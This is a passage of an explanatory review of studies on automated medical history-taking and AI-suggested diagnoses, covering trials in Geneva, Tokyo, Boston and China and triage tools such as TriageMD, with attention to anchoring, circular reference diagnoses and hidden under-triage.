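The Japanese trial was a response to an earlier one in Geneva, which had not shown whether the history or the list of possible diagnoses was helping doctors. Schwitzguebel, Jeckelmann and colleagues studied 59 patients who came to an emergency outpatient unit with problems in the limbs, back or chest wall (*Differential Diagnosis Assessment in Ambulatory Care With an Automated Medical History–Taking Device*, 2019). For about half the patients, the resident read a printed report from an intake program called DIAANA before the interview. The report summarized the patient's answers and listed possible diagnoses. For the others, the resident had no report.

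A senior physician who hadn't seen the report listed the plausible diagnoses for each patient. Residents who had the report named 75% of these diagnoses on average, compared with 59% for residents without it. The software alone listed 73%. The report helped mostly in more complicated cases and made little difference when the senior physician had listed only one or two diagnoses.

This score counts the correct diagnoses that a resident names and takes nothing off for wrong ones, so it favors long lists. Schwitzguebel and colleagues found that residents left out 10% of DIAANA's correct suggestions and included 21% of its incorrect ones. They calculated that residents who accepted every suggestion would have scored 85%, but those residents would also have been considering DIAANA's wrong suggestions, about five per patient.

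A big advantage of the Geneva trial over the Japanese one is that the residents went on to question and examine a real patient, so they could have corrected a mistake in the report. The trial doesn't show how often they did. Such mistakes were certainly possible with DIAANA. A patient who failed to select "ankle" as the site of the problem would never be asked about ankle injuries, and the summary would contain nothing about them. Twenty of the 29 residents who used the report wanted to see the patient's complete answers, although the researchers had expected the summary to be enough.

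A second Geneva study provides weaker evidence than its size suggests. Healey, Schwitzguebel and Spechbach (2025), in *Differential Diagnosis Assessment in Ambulatory Care With a Digital Health History Device*, tested a newer version on 101 patients and found that residents named 79.3% of the diagnoses with the report and 70.5% without it. They recruited the group without reports first, in early 2019, and the group with reports in two later periods, the second during the pandemic. The difference was statistically significant only after they adjusted for other factors, such as the number of diagnoses to find. They also give two figures for the software's accuracy, 72% and 81.6%. The company that developed the program has since gone into liquidation, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinics*, a review of AI in cardiology.

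In *Evaluation of a Medical Interview-Assistance System Using Artificial Intelligence for Resident Physicians* (2023), Kanazawa, Fujibayashi and colleagues had 20 first-year residents in Tokyo interview actors playing patients with ten different diseases. For half of the patients, each resident had an intake report that listed ten suggested diagnoses. The resident's three diagnoses included the correct one in 56.1% of the interviews with a report and 39.3% of those without.

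Two diseases account for most of that benefit. With the report, residents identified pheochromocytoma (a rare tumour of the adrenal gland) in seven of nine interviews and sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) in seven of ten. Without it, they identified each disease once in ten interviews. For the other eight diseases together, the success rates were about 52% with the report and 47% without it. A list plausibly helps most with diseases that a new doctor wouldn't think of, but removing the two best results after seeing them will shrink almost any effect.

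For three diseases, residents did worse with the report. The largest drop was for Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Residents recognised it in eight of nine interviews without the report and five of ten with it. The difference could be due to chance, and Kanazawa and colleagues don't say whether the syndrome was on the software's list. Residents asked about as many questions with the report (40 on average) as without it (41), though the report may have changed what they asked about.

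### Newer experiments with language models

The Japanese design gave every doctor the same automated history but showed only some of them the suggested diagnoses. No one appears to have repeated it with a language model, though several experiments test parts of it.

The most similar study is *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, in which 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, a system built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses as the doctor talked. In the other 120, it produced suggestions but did not display them. The researchers could therefore measure how often doctors made the same mistake as the software without seeing its suggestions, which the Japanese study's count of commission errors could not show.

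When the software was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) where the doctor could see the suggestion and 19 of 47 (40.4%) where the doctor couldn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant. These rates are very close to the 56.1% and 39.9% in the Japanese follow-up. The two studies counted matches differently, but both suggest that many of the matches that look like copying would have occurred even if the doctor hadn't seen the suggestion.

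Overall, the suggestions helped. After statistical adjustment, the doctor's three answers included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the suggestions and 62.3% without them. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the system, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. The suggestions also appeared during the consultation, so doctors could start talking to the patient before seeing any, which an intake report doesn't allow.

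A list may be a particularly risky way to present suggestions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists either had no AI help or saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis, its five most likely diagnoses in order, or step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was only 2.5 percentage points higher with the ranked list than with no help, which was not a statistically significant difference. When GPT-4's top suggestion was wrong, radiologists with the list gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis.

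Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking about what might be missing. A list of reflux, gastritis and gallstones could have that effect in the case of the woman with angina, because it looks as if somebody has already considered the alternatives. But GPT-4 didn't make its mistakes on the same cases in each format, so some of the difference may come from the list group having more tempting wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show how many radiologists would have chosen those answers unaided.

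Automated advice can greatly improve average accuracy and still introduce errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, physicians changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

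Physicians who had the right answer were more likely to give it up when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which sources seemed convincing. The physicians had also committed to an answer before seeing the model's, unlike a doctor who starts with an intake report.

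### Errors in the history itself

The Japanese trial isolated the effect of the list by giving both groups the same automated history, so it could not test the effect of errors in that history. An error would have lowered both groups' scores and left the difference between them unchanged. For example, if the woman with angina had been one of the 16 patients and the software had recorded only "burning chest pain after dinner", physicians with and without the list would probably have written "reflux", and the trial would have shown no harm from the list.

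Her case might have been excluded, because one of the researchers checked that a physician could work out the right diagnosis from each history. This check is sensible when testing a list of suggested diagnoses, but it tends to exclude any history that is missing the decisive fact. The physicians also couldn't find such a fact themselves, because they couldn't question the patient, unlike the doctors in the same group's 2022 study in a working hospital.

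Some of the histories may still have been poor. Physicians without the list were right in only 39% of the cases where the software's list had failed. Those patients may have had unusual symptoms, or the software may have failed to collect information that both its list and the physicians' diagnoses depended on. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because no doctor took a second history from the same patients.

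The other trials of intake reports don't fill the gap. In Tokyo, researchers entered the patients' answers into the software from prepared scripts, so nobody forgot a symptom or misread a question. In Geneva, real patients answered the questions, but residents received either the whole report or none of it. If a bad history misled some residents while a good list of diagnoses helped others, the result would show only the net effect.

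A direct test would take histories known to be complete and remove one important fact, such as the uphill walk, from some of them. Doctors would get either the complete or the incomplete version, with or without a list of suggested diagnoses, and all of them could question the patient. If removing the fact harmed their decisions as much without the list as with it, withholding the list would not help a patient like the woman with angina.

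## What happened when clinics used automated intake

Doctors in a working clinic have more chances to correct a bad intake report than doctors in most experiments, because they can question the patient, order tests and see the patient again. But they are also under more time pressure. Studies of automated intake in Boston, western China, Japan and a US virtual clinic found that doctors were mostly satisfied and visits were shorter, with no sign that doctors copied the reports wholesale. None of the researchers tracked what doctors did with wrong reports, so nobody knows how often errors go uncorrected.

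### A hundred patients in Boston

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE between April and November 2025 at a large primary care practice. The patients had booked an urgent visit for a new problem that triage staff didn't consider an emergency. Up to five days before the visit, they discussed the problem with AMIE in a text chat. One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them then saw a clinician. Research staff had emailed the clinician the transcript and a summary, including AMIE's possible diagnoses.

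A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if, for example, the patient became distressed or the conversation seemed likely to cause harm, but no doctor had to stop one. Supervisors spoke up in three cases, to correct the date of an operation, to ask a patient about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and to tell another patient when to seek emergency care. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which appeared days after *The Lancet* published the study, reports that supervisors corrected or supplemented up to six chats.

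No chat was stopped for safety reasons, which is good evidence that the chats went smoothly but weaker evidence that the reports were accurate. A chat with the woman who had angina could be calm and courteous throughout yet include no question about exertion, and a supervisor might not notice the gap. Supervisors also spoke to each patient afterwards to correct any errors they had spotted, which an ordinary clinic wouldn't do. The study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints, and none of the participants needed emergency care.

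Other doctors later read the chats and rated how well AMIE had taken each history. They gave unfavourable ratings for past illnesses in two cases, family history in four and medication in one. This suggests that AMIE rarely missed an obvious question, although the doctors couldn't know what the patient would have answered when it did.

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of those surveys, the clinician said they had no chance to read the report. In 25 of the other 44 (57%), the clinician thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit. In eight, the clinician thought it definitely or probably hadn't. Clinicians said they trusted the information in 28 of the 44 and distrusted it in one.

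So clinicians thought the reports influenced care, but the survey doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. One question was why the report had been helpful or unhelpful, and the first sample answer was that the information let them "focus my questions more narrowly". That saves time when the report is right, but a wrong report can narrow the questions too far.

In interviews, clinicians said their visits had shifted from gathering information to verifying it. Verification is more likely to catch a wrong date or drug name than to reveal a missing fact. The supervising doctors liked AMIE too, but warned about over-reliance and anchoring.

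### When the doctor's diagnosis is the answer key

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The diagnosis was in the top three for 73 patients and came first for 55. This is a good result for software that couldn't examine anyone or open a medical record. But many of the final diagnoses used to score the lists came from clinicians who could have read the lists.

Three internists chose the reference diagnoses by reviewing each patient's records eight weeks after the visit. They did not see AMIE's output, but the clinicians who wrote those records had received it. A test, such as a scan or blood test, confirmed the diagnosis for 46 patients. Of the 52 diagnoses without a confirming test, 35 were what the clinician had presumed at the visit and 17 were made by a specialist.

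Suppose the woman with angina had been one of the 35, and AMIE had ranked reflux first. Her doctor reads the list, agrees and prescribes an acid blocker. She happens to walk less for a few weeks, so the pain eases and she doesn't come back. The internists then find reflux in her record and nothing that contradicts it, so AMIE's diagnosis counts as correct and the doctor's decision looks sound. In a study designed this way, the software's score rises when doctors anchor on its suggestions.

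Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. If AMIE's list included the right diagnosis in 40 of the 52 untested cases, its true accuracy would be 77%. If the clinicians then adopted a wrong diagnosis from the list in six of the other 12, the internists would find agreement in 46 of 52 cases, or 88%.

The real effect is unknown, but there are reasons to think it was smaller. Clinicians hadn't read the report before at least 16 visits, and many serious illnesses would have become obvious within eight weeks. AMIE's accuracy remained high for the 46 patients with a confirming test, and Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups.

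Two of the Google researchers, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), note in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that accuracy tended to be higher when the reference diagnosis was the clinician's presumption alone. Anchoring would produce that pattern, but so would easy cases, because doctors rarely order tests for an obvious cold. Tests don't completely remove the effect of anchoring, since the doctor chooses which ones to order. If gallstones are on the list of possible diagnoses, an ultrasound may well find some, and the doctor may look no further for the cause of the pain.

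The same problem affects the study's comparison between AMIE and the clinicians. Raters who didn't know the source of each list of diagnoses judged the two equally good in 67 of 98 cases, preferred the clinician's in 18 and AMIE's in 13. The clinicians could see AMIE's list when they made their own, so some of the similarity could come from borrowing, and the comparison doesn't show how well the clinicians would have done without AMIE.

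The ten patients whose final diagnosis was missing from AMIE's list would be the most informative. Someone eventually made that diagnosis in each case, so the list didn't mislead everyone permanently, but the published results don't show whether the clinician made it at the first visit or only after following the list for a while.

AMIE's internal record of its reasoning suggests that some of its failures began early. In the 55 conversations that ended with the right diagnosis in first place, its working list of diagnoses became more accurate as the chat went on. In the other 43, the list was about as accurate at the end as at the start, but AMIE's confidence still rose in much the same way. AMIE may have based its questions on a wrong early guess and so never asked the one that would have corrected it, or those cases may have been too hard to solve by chat. Either way, a doctor couldn't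 use AMIE's confidence to decide which reports to doubt.

Circular reference diagnoses are a problem in larger studies too. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits. The clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of visits and its top suggestion in 60.9%. Because they could see the list, the review treats these figures as measures of agreement, not accuracy. Researchers could separate agreement from accuracy by having the AI write a list for every patient and hiding it from a random half of the clinicians, much as the Spanish researchers did in simulated consultations.

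### Fifteen seconds with the report

The largest trial of automated intake took place at two hospitals in western China between February and April 2025. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports results for 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 fields. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot called PreA before the visit, either on their own or with help from staff, or to have an ordinary visit.

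PreA interviewed each patient for about three and a half minutes. It then wrote a report containing the patient's history, suggested tests, and up to three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each. For patients who hadn't used PreA, the specialist received only their age and sex.

Visits averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it, a reduction of 28.7%. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each PreA report. Most people can read about 60 words of English in that time, so most of the specialists were probably skimming, and they may have gone straight to the suggested diagnoses. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for making decisions, 63 named the suggested diagnoses as one of its most valuable features.

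Specialists may have saved the 76 seconds by skipping only questions that the patient had already answered, or they may also have skipped some that would have exposed a mistake in the report. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, notes that the trial didn't measure diagnostic accuracy, repeat visits or harm to patients, so we can't tell which happened. Basu adds that part of the saving came from shifting work to patients, who spent more time with PreA than the specialists saved.

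Participating specialists also saw more patients per shift than matched colleagues who weren't in the trial (28.5 against 24.8). This comparison wasn't randomized, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap. Still, it suggests that a busy hospital will use the time saved to see more patients, which would leave doctors no extra time to check the report.

### A classifier that couldn't tell the notes apart

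The PreA study looked for automation bias and anchoring, on the assumption that if specialists were adopting PreA's output, their notes would differ systematically from notes on patients who hadn't used it. A classifier was trained on two thirds of the notes, which included 576 from the two PreA groups and 300 from the control group, and then used to sort the rest. Its F1 score was 0.57.

An F1 score combines precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of notes labelled "PreA" that really came from PreA visits, and recall is the share of PreA notes that the classifier found:

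> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

About 66% of the notes came from PreA visits, so a classifier that flipped a coin for each note would have a precision of about 0.66, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.57. The real classifier did no better. The researchers called the result "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

That conclusion is reasonable if "direct adoption" means copying PreA's text. But specialists read the report on the patient's phone, to stop them from pasting it into their notes, so there was little copied text to find. Anchoring can happen without copying. A doctor who reads "reflux" on the phone and then types it into the notes produces a note like any other about reflux, including those in the control group.

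The number of affected notes could also be small. If PreA suggested a wrong diagnosis in 10% of the 576 cases and specialists followed it half the time, about 29 notes across 24 medical fields would contain a wrong diagnosis because of PreA. A classifier trained on fewer than 600 notes could easily miss them, though 29 misdiagnosed patients would be a serious problem for a hospital. PreA may also have led some specialists to the right diagnosis, and those gains could offset the errors in an average, as seems to have happened in the Japanese vignette trial.

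The researchers also compared the notes section by section and found no significant differences. For diagnoses, tests and treatments, they compared only how many the specialist had written down, so writing "reflux" instead of "angina" would not have changed the count.

Missing documentation weakens the evidence further. When the researchers compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes, the diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases. The reports and notes disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on whether the researchers compared history, diagnosis or tests. In the rest, the specialist had left that part of the note blank, including roughly three in ten notes for diagnosis. The classifier used the same notes, and the blank fields gave it no information about the doctors' reasoning.

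Excluding blanks, the specialists agreed with at least 92% of PreA's diagnoses, counting near matches and alternatives as agreement. Even allowing for this generous scoring, agreement this high could mean that PreA was nearly always right or that the specialists often went along with it. The trial doesn't show which, because it had no independent reference diagnosis and no figure for how often specialists would have agreed with reports they hadn't seen.

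Experts rated the quality of PreA's diagnoses at 4.49 out of 5 and the specialists' at 2.49. But the ratings included blank specialist notes, which would presumably score badly. The published comparison also leaves out cases in which PreA and the specialist disagreed, which are the most likely to contain a PreA error that the specialist caught.

Basu argues that failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than a record of whether doctors adopted, changed or rejected each suggestion. Basu also thinks a future trial should count how often the chatbot omits an important finding, reports an unsupported one or anchors the doctor's judgment. The PreA researchers planted no errors, and giving false information to real patients' doctors would be hard to justify. But they could have looked for PreA's own errors, for example by comparing its reports with recordings of the visits.

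### Sixteen diagnostic errors in a Japanese hospital

*Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* (Kawamura, Harada and colleagues, 2022) looked for diagnostic errors by working backwards from unplanned hospital admissions. It reviewed the records of 146 patients who had used AI Monshin at Nagano Chuo hospital's internal medicine clinic between July 2019 and June 2020 and were admitted unexpectedly within 14 days of their visit. The vignette trial used the same intake system and drew its cases from the same hospital.

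An unplanned admission can be a sign that the doctor missed something, though 103 of these patients entered hospital on the day of the visit. At least two reviewers judged each case with a standard checklist. They found diagnostic errors in 16 of the 146 cases (11.0%, 95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.2%). None of the errors caused death or permanent harm, but 14 may have caused temporary harm, in 12 cases by starting or prolonging a hospital stay. The median time from the first visit to the final diagnosis was three days.

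The hospital reached a final diagnosis for 138 of the patients, and AI Monshin had listed it for exactly half. Doctors made errors in five of the 69 cases where the list included the final diagnosis (7.2%) and in 11 of the 69 where it didn't (15.9%). The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.18). (The paper's discussion section states this comparison the wrong way round, but its results and its table of cases agree on the direction.)

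The study found no clear association between the accuracy of the list and the doctors' errors, but it was too small to rule one out. The odds of an error were 2.4 times as high when the list lacked the diagnosis, with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 7.4, which is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. Even a clear association wouldn't prove that the list caused the errors, because the cases the software missed may have been harder for doctors too, as in the vignette trial.

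Kawamura and colleagues compare their 11.0% error rate with rates of 13.7% and 20.9% in earlier studies of similar patients, and conclude that automated intake seems to reduce diagnostic errors. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the study had no comparison group at the same hospital, the earlier studies had different patients and reviewers, and the confidence interval for the 11.0% includes 13.7%.

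The descriptions of individual cases are more useful. In four of the 16 errors, the doctor's wrong first diagnosis was on the software's list.

| Patient | Complaint | Doctor's first diagnosis (place on the list) | Final diagnosis (place on the list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 76 | Abdominal pain | Acid reflux (4th) | Inflamed gallbladder (absent) |
| Man, 66 | Abdominal pain | Constipation (4th) | Blocked intestine (absent) |
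| Woman, 77 | Palpitations | Heart failure (10th) | Clot in the lung (absent) |
| Man, 55 | Blood in the stool | Infection of the intestine (3rd) | Bleeding from pouches in the bowel wall (1st) |

The first three cases are consistent with an error passing from the report to the doctor's decision. The software left out the right diagnosis and listed a plausible wrong one, which the doctor chose. Kawamura and colleagues count four commission errors among the 69 patients whose list lacked the final diagnosis, but the fourth patient's list ranked it first, so the count should be three (about 4%).

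Even these three may be unrelated to the list. Any doctor might think of constipation in a man with abdominal pain, and a doctor influenced by the list would be more likely to choose an item near the top than the tenth. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors read the lists.

In the other 12 cases, the doctor's first diagnosis wasn't on the list, or the doctor hadn't reached one. Five of these patients left with a diagnosis of a cold or similar infection but turned out to have something worse, such as a kidney infection or an inflamed gallbladder. The list included the final diagnosis in four of the 12 cases, though it ranked eighth or lower in three of them. Most of the errors at Nagano Chuo therefore look like mistakes doctors made on their own, and a few might not have happened if the doctor had taken the list more seriously.

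The study is less informative about faulty histories. Reviewers found problems with the history in four of the 16 cases, compared with 13 for the ordering of tests, but they worked from the records of the first visit. If the software and the doctor had both failed to ask the woman with angina about exertion, her record would not mention it, and a reviewer might not notice the omission. In three cases, the intake history lacked an important past illness. Kawamura and colleagues say that a doctor could easily have filled such gaps by asking the patient or checking earlier notes, but they don't report whether the doctors did.

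The method also misses anyone who wasn't admitted within two weeks. If the woman with angina went home with an acid blocker and had a heart attack in the third week, the study wouldn't include her.

### Advice below the edge of the screen

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 visits in June and July 2024 to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic that used K Health's intake system. Patients answered about 25 questions in five minutes, and the software used their answers and medical records to suggest diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw each patient by video.

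The main result is that the physician's decisions matched the AI's advice on every point in 262 visits (56.8%). This is hard to interpret because physicians had to scroll down to see the advice, and nobody recorded whether they did. Physicians whose decisions matched the advice may have followed it or reached the same decisions without reading it, and those whose decisions differed may have rejected it or never seen it.

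Other physicians then scored both sets of decisions, using the patient's intake answers and a transcript of the video visit. They rated the AI's advice as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions as optimal in 67.1%. They scored the AI higher in 20.8% of visits, the physician higher in 11.3%, and the two equally in the rest.

These scores probably overstate the AI's performance. The scorers knew which decisions were the AI's. K Health paid for the study, and some of its employees helped with the scoring. The researchers also limited the sample to types of complaint for which earlier work had shown the software to be accurate, and excluded 133 visits in which the software had withheld its advice because of uncertainty about whether the patient needed emergency care.

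The study comes closest to showing that physicians caught errors in the visits where they did better than the AI. Zeltzer and colleagues found that physicians were better at adapting to information that changed during the consultation. A physician who learns about the uphill walk on the video call can change the decision, but the software's advice was already fixed by then. However, the physician could have made the right decision without knowing about the AI's error.

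If a physician adopted an error from the AI's advice, the visit would be among those in which both received the same below-optimal score. Based on the published figures, these made up about 9.6% of visits, or 44 of the 461. This isn't an estimate of how many errors reached physicians' decisions, because many of these decisions may have been "reasonable", the next score below optimal, and the AI and the physician could have received the same score for different mistakes. Anyone looking for such errors could start with those 44 visits, provided the clinic also recorded what each physician had read.

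### A trial that records what doctors do with the draft

In *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, Chitla, Cui and Li (2026) describe a registered trial that should address the question more directly. They planned to randomly assign about 150 visits at specialist clinics in China to ordinary intake, an AI summary of the patient's history, or a summary with a suggested diagnosis and treatment plan. They would also record whether the physician used, edited or discarded the AI's draft, and compare the final diagnosis with an expert's. If the expert works independently of the physician's notes, this would avoid the circularity of the Boston study.

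The trial was due to end in April 2026, and its registry entry lists no results. It may also be too small. Each group has about 50 visits, so if the AI made a serious error in one report in ten, the physicians in each AI group would have only about five errors to catch.

| Study | What it measured | Could it have detected an error passing from report to decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, Boston | Safety of the chats, clinicians' opinions, and how often AMIE's list included the final diagnosis | Only where a later test or specialist contradicted the clinician, and the results don't trace any such case back to the report |
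| PreA trial, China | Length of visits, patients' and doctors' ratings, and average differences between notes | It could have detected widespread copying, but not individual wrong diagnoses |
| Kawamura and colleagues, Japan | Diagnostic errors in patients admitted within 14 days | Partly: it found three errors that fit the pattern, but not whether the doctor had read the list |
| Zeltzer and colleagues, US virtual clinic | Agreement between the AI and physicians, and the quality of each one's decisions | No, because nobody recorded whether physicians saw the advice |
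| Chitla and colleagues, China (no results listed) | Diagnostic accuracy, and whether physicians use, edit or discard the AI's draft | Yes in principle, but probably too few errors to estimate a rate |

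## When intake decides who is seen and how soon

In the clinic studies, a doctor who received a bad report still met the patient and could ask about the pain. Some intake tools also determine how soon the doctor sees the patient, or whether they meet at all. The clinic queues patients by the urgency level or service the tool assigns, so a patient whose level is too low waits before the doctor who could correct the mistake opens the case. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, warns that such a patient may wait "unseen in an inbox".

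### An invented case of under-triage

On a Monday evening, the woman with angina opens her practice's online form and chooses "heartburn" from a list of complaints. The software follows up with questions about trouble swallowing, vomiting blood and unintended weight loss, and she truthfully answers no to each. The software rates her request as routine and tells her to expect a reply within five working days.

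The next morning, the duty doctor opens the 20 requests that the software marked urgent. Staff read the other 100 when they have time, so hers stays unread. On Thursday the pain comes on while she is sitting still, which can mean a heart attack is close. She thinks about calling an ambulance but doesn't, because she has already told the practice about the pain and the reply suggested it could wait. The following Monday, a doctor reads her request, phones her to ask what she was doing when the pain started, and sends an ambulance because of her answer.

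This doctor made no diagnostic error. The practice's records show a routine request answered within five working days, so nothing in them would prompt anyone to look for a mistake.

### Why the mistake stays hidden

A reviewer can find a wrong diagnosis in an intake report by comparing it with the final record, for example when the report lists reflux and the final diagnosis is angina. But under-triage may leave only a delay, which looks like ordinary waiting.

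Staff also get uneven feedback on the software's errors. When it rates a minor problem as urgent, a doctor sees the patient that day and discovers the mistake. Staff may not hear about a serious problem rated as routine until weeks later, if ever. They could come to think the software is overcautious even if it regularly misses emergencies. Checking for missed emergencies is slow. If one in 100 requests rated routine is really urgent, someone has to review about 100 requests to find it, which is the work the software was supposed to save. Once a doctor opens the case, the low rating may influence what the doctor looks for, as the nurses' mentions of heart failure seem to have done in Ly's study.

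England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) found few formal reports of harm from online consultation tools, but staff at the practices it visited described actual or potential harm and acknowledged that they hadn't always reported it. HSSIB's *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice* describes one delayed diagnosis. A patient with a history of skin cancer used an online form to report a new skin problem, and a GP made a non-urgent referral, which was appropriate at the time. While waiting, the patient sent a second request because the problem was getting worse, but didn't mention the earlier cancer. Administrative staff rated this request as routine because they assumed a specialist was already following the patient. Two weeks later, a GP suspected a more aggressive cancer, and the patient later needed complex surgery.

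People made that decision, so the case isn't evidence about urgency levels set by software, but it does show how missing information can lead to a delay. The local investigator thought that the form's questions had contributed, as had how well the form worked with the systems that held the patient's history.

Several tools that HSSIB saw used AI to advise on urgency, but staff had a mixed understanding of what it did and how accurate it was. Some practices limited the number of online requests per day, partly because an unread request could contain an unknown risk. With a limit, that risk falls instead on patients who can't send a request. HSSIB's investigators saw a father ask at reception for an urgent appointment for his son after finding the online form closed. The receptionist told him that none were left and that he would have to call 111, the NHS advice line. HSSIB's *Workforce and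 patient safety* recommends that NHS England evaluate the risks of these tools and includes NHS England's reply that it was working on this.

### A wrong first choice

The woman's wait began when she chose "heartburn", because that choice determined which questions the software would ask. The developers of TriageMD, a recent chatbot, measured this step separately. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chatbot guides patients using 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association family guide. The study appeared in *Nature Health* on 23 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care*.

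TriageMD uses the patient's age, sex and main concern to pick a flowchart. It then asks the chart's yes/no questions in conversation until it reaches a recommendation, such as self-care or emergency care. If a reply is vague or off topic, it asks again. In tests with simulated patients, it picked the right chart for 84.66% of 2,000 opening statements. It handled 99.10% of 37,200 replies acceptably, usually by interpreting the reply correctly or stopping to check.

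The 99.10% applies to single replies, so small errors add up over a conversation. If a chart takes six replies and the errors are independent, the share of conversations without a mistake is:

> 0.8466 × 0.9910⁶ ≈ 0.80

Of every 100 conversations, 20 go wrong, and about 15 of those would start with the wrong chart. Some of those 15 could still end at the right urgency level by luck.

Once TriageMD is on the wrong chart, following it accurately doesn't help. The program checks whether each reply answers the question, but not whether the question suits the patient. If it asks the woman about trouble swallowing and she types "no, it only hurts when I walk uphill", the program could record a clear no and move on, and a doctor who later reviewed the path would find every step correct.

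Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TriageMD can't yet detect or recover from choosing the wrong chart. They suggest also showing patients the three closest charts, which included the right one 95.29% of the time. But a patient convinced she has heartburn would probably pick the heartburn chart even if it was the wrong one.

Real patients may be harder to match than the simulated ones. Language models wrote the opening statements after reading the name and description of the right chart, so the test leaves out patients who describe their problem in words that fit a different chart. Vague statements also lowered accuracy. TriageMD chose correctly for 90.60% of the statements written by GPT-4o but only 79.60% of those written by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, whose statements tended to be more generic. TriageMD often had trouble choosing when a patient mentioned related symptoms together, such as chest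 pain and shortness of breath, and a wrong choice in these cases could be especially dangerous.

### How often real urgency levels are too low

Audits with written cases, such as the test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, can't show what happens to patients in a queue. For *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for prospective studies with real primary care patients up to November 2025 and found only four, all of rule-based tools. Reported under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, and none of the studies assessed harm to patients.

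The 17.2% comes from a Finnish study that compared the Omaolo symptom checker with nurses in 877 cases. Omaolo rated 151 of those cases as less urgent than the nurse did. *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* still reports that 97.6% of Omaolo's ratings were safe, because the researchers counted many of the lower ratings as safe and only 21 ratings as unsafe. They reviewed those 21 and found that none had compromised the patient's safety. But a nurse had also assessed every patient, so the study can't show what would have happened if the clinic had relied on Omaolo alone.

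Nurses working without such software also under-triage some patients. Basu describes an audit of 5.3 million US emergency department visits in which the assigned priority was too low in only 3.3%. But among patients who needed a life-saving intervention, about a third had not received the highest priority on arrival. A low overall rate can hide these errors because most patients are not in danger. To judge whether its software is safe, a clinic should therefore check how many of the seriously ill patients it rated too low.

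### When staff can overrule the software

In some services, a person can change the computed urgency level before it takes effect. When someone calls a Dutch out-of-hours service, a nurse picks one of 56 main complaints and enters the caller's answers. The Netherlands Triage Standard program then computes an urgency level, ranging from an immediate ambulance to telephone advice. The nurse can raise or lower it, often after asking a GP.

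Two research teams listened to recordings of these calls and compared the levels with the patients' eventual diagnoses. *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* (Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,269 people with symptoms of a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage that often precedes a stroke. *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* (Spek, Venekamp and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,833 adults who called during the COVID-19 pandemic.

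Nurses at the Mayo Clinic's US telephone service could ask an emergency physician for a second opinion on the computed level. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,196 of these consultations.

| Study | Kept | Raised | Lowered | Dangerous cases rated urgent enough (computed → final) | Other cases given a lower level (computed → final) |
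|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erkelens and colleagues, possible stroke | 57.4% | 28.7% | 13.9% | 72% → 86% | 48% → 40% |
| Spek and colleagues, breathlessness | 69.8% | 12.4% | 17.7% | 56% → 54% | 61% → 65% |
| Fogelson and colleagues, mixed complaints | 56.0% | 10.0% | 34.0% | Not measured | Not measured |

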